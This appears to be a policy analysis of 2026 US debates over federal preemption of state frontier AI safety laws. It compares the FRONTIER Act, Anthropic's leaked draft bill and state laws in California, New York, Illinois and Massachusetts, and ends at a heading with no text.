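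Loyalty is also worth less if the allies would not return it. Safety advocates had no guarantee that child safety groups would refuse the separate trade they were offered in June 2026. Coalition members also disagree about many issues besides preemption. Transformer reported that labor unions had opposed state restrictions on data centers and helped defeat bills in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Safety groups can expect such allies to help when their interests coincide, as they did over the moratorium, but probably not to help out of gratitude.

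Many deals would not require a betrayal. Child safety groups and unions, for example, would lose very little under the FRONTIER Act's preemption. Hashim favored narrow preemption partly for this reason. His argument about trust counts strongly against the broad trade that Leicht and Ball proposed, but much less against the July bill.

Some opponents of preempting frontier rules would be no more loyal to child safety groups than Leicht would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants states to remain free to regulate frontier AI, with at most a very narrow exception for what federal law already covers. But he is open to preemption on content labeling, deepfakes and child safety, which he considers ordinary regulatory questions. Child safety groups would object to that as strongly as they objected to the moratorium.

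### What Anthropic's draft bill contained

These arguments got an unusual test in October 2026, when a weak bill came from Anthropic, the developer best known for supporting regulation. In June the company had called for the government to be able to block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). It also wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, Quartz (2026) reported. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

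On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with lawmakers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. "Imminent" is a much stricter condition than the "significant risk" in Anthropic's June framework, because a model could be very dangerous for months before anyone could show that a disaster was close.

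Even then, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft made Nathan Calvin of Encode "viscerally angry", and he noticed that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

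Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force.

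| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can stop a model** | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| **When the developer is heard** | Usually before the order, but afterward in an urgent case | In court; the timing in an emergency is unclear |
| **Who checks the developer** | Outside auditors, who need a license to judge the plans of very large developers | Registered evaluators who certify themselves |
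| **Who can raise the standards** | The Commerce Department, for safety plans | Only Congress |
| **State power to suspend a model** | Uncertain | None on grounds of catastrophic risk |

Hashim also thought Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions for company security and for handling models that break out of containment or automate AI research.

### Would it make a dangerous model harder to stop?

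Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order blocking or restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. Hashim wrote that the draft "arguably" made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

Their claim is most convincing for the states. A state legislature can now ban the release of a model with certain dangers, and a state court can enforce the ban. The draft would end both powers. In return, it would create a federal procedure with conditions so strict that officials might rarely meet them.

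The comparison is less clear for the federal government. No current law exists specifically to stop a dangerous model, but the administration used export controls to stop one in the Fable 5 case. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any agency or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the government could use export controls this way again, and the draft would give it one more option. Restrictions on who can act, or how, are also not unique to Anthropic's proposal, since the FRONTIER Act would limit officials to a single procedure for imminent catastrophic risks.

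The two proposals differ more in when the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop one in an emergency and hear the company's objections afterward, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first, while the model might still be running. A few days' delay could matter if the model were already helping someone attack a power grid.

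The weak rules for evaluators would make the government's task harder. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors without licensing standards to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers also choose and pay their auditors under the FRONTIER Act, but a lenient auditor could lose its license. The evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A department that had to prove its case in court might therefore depend on evidence from someone the developer had hired.

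### Anthropic's defense and revision

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put the company on the defensive. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Cimino said that the text turned the June framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Amodei's ideas about slowing AI development were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

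He defended the court procedure as a balance. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but the standard should not be so high that officials can never use it. He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The damage thresholds were taken directly from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

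The worry about abuse is reasonable after the Fable 5 case. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its models hard to block, and an outsider can't easily separate the two motives. Mowshowitz concluded that the company worried more about rules the government might enforce against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

Mowshowitz also thought Cimino's comparison to workplace safety law worked against the draft. That law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, even though workplace accidents are an ordinary kind of danger, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz wanted a formal procedure that stops the model first and lets the company challenge the decision quickly. He thought this would be much better than the improvised action against Fable 5, which he said had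 damaged relations with US allies.

Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted state safety laws to be overridden only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He conceded that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

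Mowshowitz welcomed the revision but still found the position unacceptable, because he did not think the draft came close to a very strong standard. He also worried that if the developer most friendly to regulation asked for weak rules, lawmakers might treat those rules as the upper limit of what is reasonable and bargain down from there. Advocates who hold out for a stronger law can raise that limit, if lawmakers take them seriously.

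The draft's rigidity best illustrates the argument about ceilings. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and the states could not fill the gap, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose cofounder Jack Clark thought AI systems might be fully able to improve themselves within a year. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

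### Amodei's November statement

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help
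- measures to slow the pace of frontier development

Embedding evaluators in AI companies would partly address the complaint that the government could see too little, and Anthropic said it had already voluntarily begun working with some. But the evaluators would need to be independent of the company to be much use in court.

In the essay, Amodei also took a new position on preemption. He wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

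This is much closer to the position of Carson and the other critics than the October draft was. The words "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for some preemption, so Amodei could still favor, for example, a single national rule on incident reports. But he had publicly moved toward the critics within about six weeks of the leak. Their objections probably contributed, though Anthropic had said in June that it wanted state laws to stand unless Congress matched its proposal.

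Advocates risked little by criticizing the draft, because it was one company's proposal and no vote was near. Amodei's new terms will be harder to get through Congress. They would require far more of developers than either House bill, and they include less preemption. According to Cimino, some members are reluctant to pass any AI law without preemption.

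## Which terms separate an acceptable compromise from a bad one?

Some members of Congress will not vote for an AI law without preemption, so advocates who want a federal law have to decide what kind of preemption they would accept. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI would support a partial law if its terms keep stronger rules possible, a position between accepting the deals on offer and holding out.

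He called the June 2026 draft "net-negative" as written, mainly because it would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He expected that as AI became more dangerous, states would adopt rules that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Congress has found it much harder than states to pass AI laws, so he feared that an inadequate 2026 framework could last indefinitely. The draft's preemption would have expired after three years, so that could happen only if Congress renewed it without improving it.

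Bullock also criticized people who rejected the draft out of hand. He expects that without a new law, the executive branch will keep improvising, as it did with Fable 5. He wanted a corrected version with narrower preemption, a clear way to penalize companies that ignore their auditors, and protection for employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. The July bill narrowed the preemption but made neither of the other changes.

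Bullock's reasoning, from his 2025 essay *AI Federalism*, is that nobody can sensibly divide authority over a new technology before knowing what problems it will cause. Five or ten years after the invention of electricity, for example, Congress could not have foreseen who should license electricians or decide which power lines to bury. He therefore wants Congress to choose its own AI policy first, override only narrow kinds of state law, and revise the division as the technology changes. Whether a bill allows this depends mostly on eight drafting terms.

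### Floor or ceiling

Safety groups give up nothing by accepting a federal floor, which is a minimum standard that states can exceed. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, California could still require a report within 24. Developers would gain little because they would still have to meet the strictest state's deadline. Members of Congress who want uniform rules would have little reason to vote for the bill.

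Under a ceiling, a company would have one deadline and one form, and no state could shorten the deadline. Safety groups would lose fairly little from a ceiling on this kind of paperwork, but much more from one on how carefully a company must test its models, because testing rules have to change as the models do. A bill could set a ceiling for reporting and a floor for safety measures.

Bullock thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development, which is largely a matter of interstate commerce. So he doesn't insist that every federal rule be a floor that states can exceed.

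### Preemption that matches the federal rules

The 2025 moratorium shows which protections people can lose when a bill overrides state laws on subjects it does not regulate. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated state laws by how likely the moratorium was to void them. Haykel judged it likely to void an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment and a Utah law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of AI. Even a general Texas privacy law was at risk, because it lets people opt out of some automated profiling.

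One-to-one preemption avoids this. Bullock would let a federal law on frontier safety displace state laws on frontier safety, but not state laws on self-driving cars. Developers would have a single set of rules on the subjects where they had new federal duties, but would still have to follow state laws on hiring and chatbots. Safety groups would trade state frontier laws for federal ones, and their allies would keep the state laws they care about.

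Bullock would also accept preemption without federal rules if Congress deliberately decided that neither it nor the states should regulate a narrow, well-understood subject. Most of the moratorium's supporters instead promised to write federal rules later. He objects that once Congress has overridden the states, it has less reason to write those rules.

A bill that displaces state laws only on the subjects it regulates can still be too broad if it describes those subjects loosely. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would have displaced certain state laws on "mental health". Bullock thought Ball meant laws on AI therapy but warned that the wording would also cover many harmless or useful laws.

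### Clauses that save state laws

A savings clause determines which state laws survive. It can exempt them by type, as the June draft did with laws of general applicability, or name individual statutes. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, points out that two proposed federal privacy laws would have overridden some state privacy laws while preserving others that protect consumers and civil rights.

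If a federal bill listed the state laws it would preserve, including Idaho's chatbot law, developers would know without a lawsuit which state laws they had to follow, and child safety groups would know they had kept Idaho's. But a list covers only laws that exist when Congress writes it. Idaho might not be able to strengthen its law later, other states might not be able to copy it, and a court could infer that Congress meant to displace every law it left out. Advocates who accept a list should therefore ask for it to cover later amendments and similar laws in other states.

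Conditions can also undo a savings clause, as the "disproportionate" burden test did in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise. A simpler protection is to instruct courts how to interpret preemption. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Anthropic's view that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". This instruction would help most with state laws that nobody thought to mention. The drawback for developers is that they would lose most of the close cases.

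### One clause, three state laws

The preemption clause in *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". A narrow version could read:

> No state may require a frontier developer to publish a catastrophic-risk plan, obtain an outside audit of that plan or report a safety incident, if a federal rule in force under this Act imposes the same kind of duty on that developer. All other state laws remain in effect.

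The narrow version replaces the broad word "development" with three specific duties. It protects a company from state rules only once a matching federal duty is in force for that company.

| State law | Under the June clause | Under the narrow clause |
|---|---|---|
| **California's frontier safety law** | Its rules on safety plans and incident reports fall | The same rules fall, but only once federal ones apply |
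| **Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material** | Almost certainly falls | Survives |
| **Idaho's chatbot safety law** | Uncertain | Survives |

California's law also protects whistleblowers. Those protections would survive the narrow clause, which does not mention whistleblowing. They might also survive the June clause, because they regulate how companies treat employees more than how they build models. The June clause would preempt the Texas ban, which restricts the purposes for which someone may develop a system, but Texas could presumably still prosecute offenders under its general criminal laws. It is unclear whether Idaho's law would survive, because companies may have to change how they train their models to obey it.

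Safety groups would lose nearly as much of California's law under the narrow preemption clause as under the broad one. Most of the state laws saved by narrowing the clause matter more to their allies, so the change would help hold the coalition together. But because the narrow clause covers only plans, audits and reports, a state could still ban the release of a model that failed a safety test. Developers who want preemption mainly to avoid such bans would get little from it.

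### How long preemption lasts

A short sunset on preemption lets states act again before AI has changed too much. Bullock noted in November 2025 that even three years might be too long, because three years earlier OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. He suggested a two-year sunset for preemption of narrow categories of state law.

The effect of a sunset also depends on which provisions expire. Under Ball's draft, only the preemption would have ended. Developers would then have faced both federal and state rules, so they would have had a strong reason to make concessions for a renewal. Under the June draft, the main federal duties would have expired too, so safety groups would also have had something to lose if Congress did nothing.

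Two years would work badly with the June draft, because companies would spend the first year preparing their plans and hiring auditors. Bullock's shorter period makes more sense if the federal duties are permanent.

Temporary preemption gives developers less certainty than permanent preemption, but they can lobby to extend it, perhaps in a must-pass bill. When preemption ends, states could presumably enforce their old laws again, but they would have to start work on any law they had put off.

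### When preemption begins

A bill can override state rules long before federal ones replace them. The FRONTIER Act sets no separate start date for its preemption clause, so the limits on the states would apply as soon as the president signed it, while companies would have a year to publish their safety plans. If the department took a year to license the first auditor, the largest companies might not need to hire one until two years after the law passed.

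A bill could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applied. Safety groups would avoid a gap in oversight. Companies would have to follow state rules and later switch to federal ones, a modest burden for developers that already comply with California's law.

Delaying preemption until the federal rules take effect would also give developers a reason to help the Commerce Department finish writing them. If preemption began at once, developers would benefit from the department being slow. But the delay would let officials who dislike preemption hold it off by stalling on the rules, so developers would probably ask for a deadline.

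### An agency's power to tighten the rules

If states can't strengthen a rule, someone else needs the power to do so. Bullock considers the power to write regulations one of the main advantages of a federal law. The Illinois audit law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which he thinks is too vague to guarantee useful audits, and it gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details. The June draft would have let CAISI set minimum audit requirements and conflict-of-interest rules.

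The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the minimum standards for safety plans at least once a year. Officials could strengthen the standards without another vote in Congress, but an administration friendly to developers could also weaken them. Congress could prevent this by writing a minimum into the law and letting the agency only add to it. The bill does roughly the opposite with its coverage thresholds, since officials may raise them, which would exempt more companies, but may never lower them.

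An agency also needs competent staff. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" and doubts that its head, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, would be especially capable. Bullock shares some of these doubts about the department, but he thinks a legal framework would still be useful if a later crisis made officials take the risks more seriously. That is a good argument for creating the federal power but a weaker one for taking power from the states in exchange, because states would lose authority they already use.

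### Enforcement by the states

Congress can set one national rule and still let the 50 state attorneys general enforce it. Developers would get uniform rules but couldn't rely on a lenient Justice Department to avoid enforcement. Safety groups would gain some protection against federal inaction, although states could enforce only the rule Congress wrote.

Both House texts give state attorneys general this power if they sign up for it, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause the state's case. The state could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. A weak federal settlement might therefore end a stronger state case. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the state's case continue or letting the state object to the settlement.

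States also need evidence, but the bill expressly guarantees access to unredacted audit reports only to federal officials. A state attorney general who thinks a company has hidden too much must ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions, and the department has 30 days to decide. A state would therefore depend on the department for some of its evidence, even if it distrusts the department.

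### Private lawsuits

A law could let people sue developers for breaking its rules. The June draft would have let whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliated against them, but neither House text expressly lets the public sue a developer for breaching its safety duties. Developers would resist such a right because they could face thousands of plaintiffs. It appeals to safety groups because private lawsuits do not depend on whoever runs the Justice Department.

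A more modest aim is to preserve the lawsuits people can already bring under state law, such as negligence claims. The June draft said that it would not change any common law remedy. The FRONTIER Act omits that sentence but protects generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Those laws probably include ordinary negligence law, but a developer could argue that Congress dropped the sentence for a reason. Developers who already expect such lawsuits to continue would lose nothing if Congress restored the sentence.

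Negligence suits also make audits more useful. Bullock expects that under the Illinois law, only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit after a disaster will discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. Both House texts protect licensed auditors from nearly all such suits. Under the FRONTIER Act, an injured person suing an auditor would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, and an auditor who had followed the rules could not be liable. Shielding auditors would make it more important that victims can still sue the developer.

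Lawsuits come after the harm, and a developer might be unable to pay the damages for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

### Can any set of terms win enough votes?

Each of these protections makes a bill less attractive to someone. In October 2025, Shakeel Hashim predicted that exemptions Democrats demanded would lose Republican votes. If he is right, there may be no deal that can keep both parties' support.

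Sponsors could keep adding exceptions to a broad preemption clause and never reach the 60 votes the bill needs in the Senate. Suppose all 53 Republicans in the outgoing Senate support the clause and no Democrats do. If an exception for child safety laws wins ten Democrats but loses four Republicans, the bill has 59 votes. If the next exception wins two Democrats but loses three Republicans, the total falls to 58.

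The June draft fits this pattern. Its sponsors limited preemption to model development and to three years, but the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom who supports a national standard. One of the commission's leaders, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. No exception would satisfy a member who holds that view. Some senior Republicans thought the preemption clause was already too narrow. Bullock conceded in 2025 that a deal acceptable to industry and the various interest groups might not be feasible.

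The main reply is that the two sides are bargaining over more than breadth. A developer that wants uniform rules loses little if states can enforce them, or if preemption waits until the federal rules are ready, and both terms matter a great deal to safety groups. In return, the groups could offer developers a single national form for incident reports, which would reduce safety very little. Such trades could add votes on one side without losing as many on the other.

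Bullock also expects clearly one-to-one preemption to win over some opponents outside the AI safety movement, such as child safety advocates. The reception of the narrower July bill partly supports this. LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge backed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, a release from Trahan's office. TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the bill's introduction and promised to keep talking to the sponsors, but did not endorse it. Six sponsors are a tiny share of the House, though, and none of this shows that 60 senators would agree.

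The bargain may not need to be final. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of earlier technologies found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area and need not settle the division of power between the federal government and the states all at once. When states went too far too fast, Congress was often able to respond quickly. Developers could therefore accept narrow preemption now and ask for more if state laws became a serious burden. Safety groups have to consider that a later Congress could widen any preemption clause they had negotiated.

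## What have the states achieved while Congress has stalled?

Safety advocates lose less by turning down a federal bill if states pass frontier safety laws in the meantime. California, New York and Illinois each enacted one between September 2025 and July 2026, and the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter proposal that legislators were still negotiating in early December. But in California and New York, the final law required much less of developers than the bill legislators first passed.

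### California's veto and second attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause a disaster, take reasonable care to prevent one, and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out large computing clusters. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the bill went much further than the European Union's AI Act. Experts told the think tank that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have considered it too burdensome.

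Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed a law that also focuses on the largest models, so strong industry opposition to SB 1047 may explain the veto better than his stated reason does.

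After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Legislators then narrowed it again. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

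The state Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that California had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Four parts of SB 1047 were missing:

- the general duty to take reasonable care against disasters, and liability for breaching it
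- the state's own requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities, since SB 53 lets each company choose its tests and describe them
- the ability to shut a model down completely
- duties on computing providers and mandatory outside audits

Large developers still have to publish a safety plan and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that includes the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings.

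### What the California case can prove

The two bills make an unusually good comparison because they had the same sponsor and the same governor. The ambitious bill failed, and the partial one became law a year later. CSIS found a similar pattern in other states, where the most demanding proposals stalled and those close to existing industry practice passed.

The comparison does not show that Wiener should have started with the weaker bill. Newsom commissioned the experts' report because of the fight over SB 1047, and the report gave SB 53 its content and much of its credibility. Without the failed bill, California might have passed nothing in 2025, but it might also have passed something like SB 53 in 2024 if Wiener had settled for disclosure.

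California's experience is also a poor guide to whether advocates should accept federal preemption. Advocates gave up no existing state power to get SB 53, and the legislature can strengthen it in any later session. A federal law that barred states from setting stricter rules would take that option away, so someone could reasonably support SB 53 and oppose such a federal bill even if it imposed the same safety duties.

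### New York's late amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it would have barred them from releasing models that posed certain risks. The attorney general could have sued violators for $10 million to $30 million.

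Technology groups then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups, although few startups spend $100 million on computing. A group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was reportedly planning a six-figure campaign against this and other AI bills in the state. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought some of the bill's definitions were too broad or unclear and that it put smaller companies at risk.

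Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The amended act doesn't ban risky releases, and it lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier versions contained. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

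The amendments brought New York's law close to California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much stricter, at 72 hours instead of 15 days, but its law is weaker on whistleblowers, whom California protects. Overall, New York's law is only slightly stronger than California's, and advocates who had counted on the June version lost most of what made that version different.

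### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. The law otherwise closely follows those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor will check each year whether a company is following its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

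Fortune (2026) reported that the bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, despite President Trump's opposition to state AI laws. Much of the technology industry fought it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Legislators still made concessions. Late amendments moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits, according to Rewind 93.5, a radio station. Another amendment made large developers pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), some of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

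California dropped mandatory audits in September 2025, and Illinois enacted them less than a year later. This is the best evidence that states raise standards in turn. But Pritzker signed the bill three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and alarm over that model might have led Illinois to require audits even if California had never passed a law.

### The Massachusetts evaluators

Massachusetts lawmakers weakened their AI proposal and then strengthened it. In January 2025, state senator Barry Finegold filed a bill that would have required a "killswitch" for the highest-risk models, much like SB 1047, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. That October, a committee replaced it with a text that borrowed SB 53's title and definition of catastrophic risk. In July 2026, the state Senate added outside evaluations and passed the AI rules as part of a large economic development bill.

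The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large developers to undergo an annual audit like the one in Illinois, publish a risk report at least every 180 days, and hire outside evaluators at least every 120 days. The evaluators would judge how dangerous the company's models are, regardless of what the company's own plan says. They would have access to its most capable models, would assess whether those models could automate AI research, and would have to publish any disagreement with the company's risk report.

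Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI opposes the Massachusetts proposal, while Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal law, written a few months later, would have preempted state rules of this kind.

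The evaluators might not be fully independent. The text forbids them to depend financially on a developer, but the developer may pay them market rates if the state has not arranged other funding. The attorney general would have a year to write standards for evaluators and look into licensing them, but the first evaluations could come due before then.

The proposal may also fail. The state House passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2 with no frontier AI rules, and negotiators from both chambers have been working on a combined text since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The Massachusetts High Technology Council, a business group, asked them to reject anything that would make the state a "regulatory outlier" (MHTC, 2026, *Letter to Legislative Leaders on EcoDev Bill*). The bill will expire if it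 does not pass by January 5, 2027. In November the House majority leader doubted that legislators would finish all 13 outstanding bills by then (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*).

### Did each state go further than the last?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mainly in who checks developers' work and how quickly developers must report incidents.

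| | Required outside checks | Deadline for incident reports | Whistleblower protection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** | Audits | 72 hours | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| **California SB 53** | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act, as amended** | None | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
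| **Illinois SB 315** | Yearly audit against the company's own plan | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| **Massachusetts Senate proposal** | Yearly audit, plus a risk evaluation every 120 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, in the 2025 version | Yes | In negotiation |

The states have moved from requiring no outside checks to requiring a yearly audit, and Massachusetts may go further. California may also return to the idea. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that California wanted mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. New York set a faster deadline for incident reports than California had, but Illinois then went back to California's slower one. Three laws are a small sample, and most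 states have no frontier safety law.

The states have made no such progress on stopping a dangerous model. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, New York dropped its ban on risky releases, and Massachusetts could not use its evaluators' findings to halt development. So none of the three state laws could replace the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

### Compliance so far

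Only California's law, SB 53, was in force during 2026, so there is little evidence of what the state laws have achieved. Bullock cites a cursory safety plan from xAI, which is disappointing but unsurprising, since SB 53 sets no minimum standard for how cautious a plan must be.

Incident reports are harder for outsiders to judge, because companies send them to the emergency services office, which does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027. A long period without fines could mean either that companies were obeying the law or that the state couldn't detect violations.

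Ratings from before the law took effect provide a rough baseline for judging it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Another scorecard graded companies on the voluntary safety commitments they made in Seoul in 2024. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse, according to CSIS. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules, so its grades may be harsh. But if similar reviews in 2027 find no more testing, advocates will have good reason to doubt that disclosure alone changes what companies do.

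### The case for taking available state law

In June 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's signature, University of Houston law professor Peter Salib (2025) argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* that people worried about AI catastrophes should stop rejecting decent state bills in the hope of better federal ones. Salib is skeptical of most AI regulation. He was replying to Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who shared his concern about catastrophic risk but wanted Congress to handle it.

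The three critics had complained about vague terms, underfunded state regulators and compliance costs for smaller developers. Salib answered that nearly every law has such faults, and that they justify rejecting a bill only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to think Congress will offer it. He saw little chance of that under an administration hostile to AI safety rules, and he thought even four years was far too long to wait, so his advice was to "take the W".

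He was right that Congress would not act soon. He also expected other states to copy a well-drafted law rather than write incompatible ones, and they largely did, though they copied California's instead of New York's. But the most valuable provision of the RAISE Act he recommended was a duty to prevent unreasonable risks, and New York removed it within a year, even though the bill had already passed both chambers.

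Salib's argument works best against a moratorium with no federal rules attached, and much less well against a bill that combines preemption with federal safety duties. If the FRONTIER Act had the votes to pass, it would be an available law too, and advocates would have to compare its terms with the state laws.

### Do state rules conflict?

Supporters of preemption say that different rules in different states confuse companies and waste their money. Fowler made this complaint about Massachusetts, saying inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from experience with other digital technologies, that a federal AI framework has to preempt the states to do any good. OpenAI would prefer every state to adopt the Illinois standard.

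So far the frontier laws differ, but none requires something that another prohibits. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's ordinary deadline and California's. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the three laws "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reviewed state AI laws of every kind from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus rather than a confusing patchwork.

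Companies will still have to file separate reports and track amendments in several states, and if Massachusetts succeeds, they will face evaluations that no other state requires. The largest developers can easily afford this. The complaint about differing state laws is more serious for AI laws that reach small businesses, such as rules on automated hiring, but a frontier safety bill does not need to replace those laws.

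### Can states judge frontier models?

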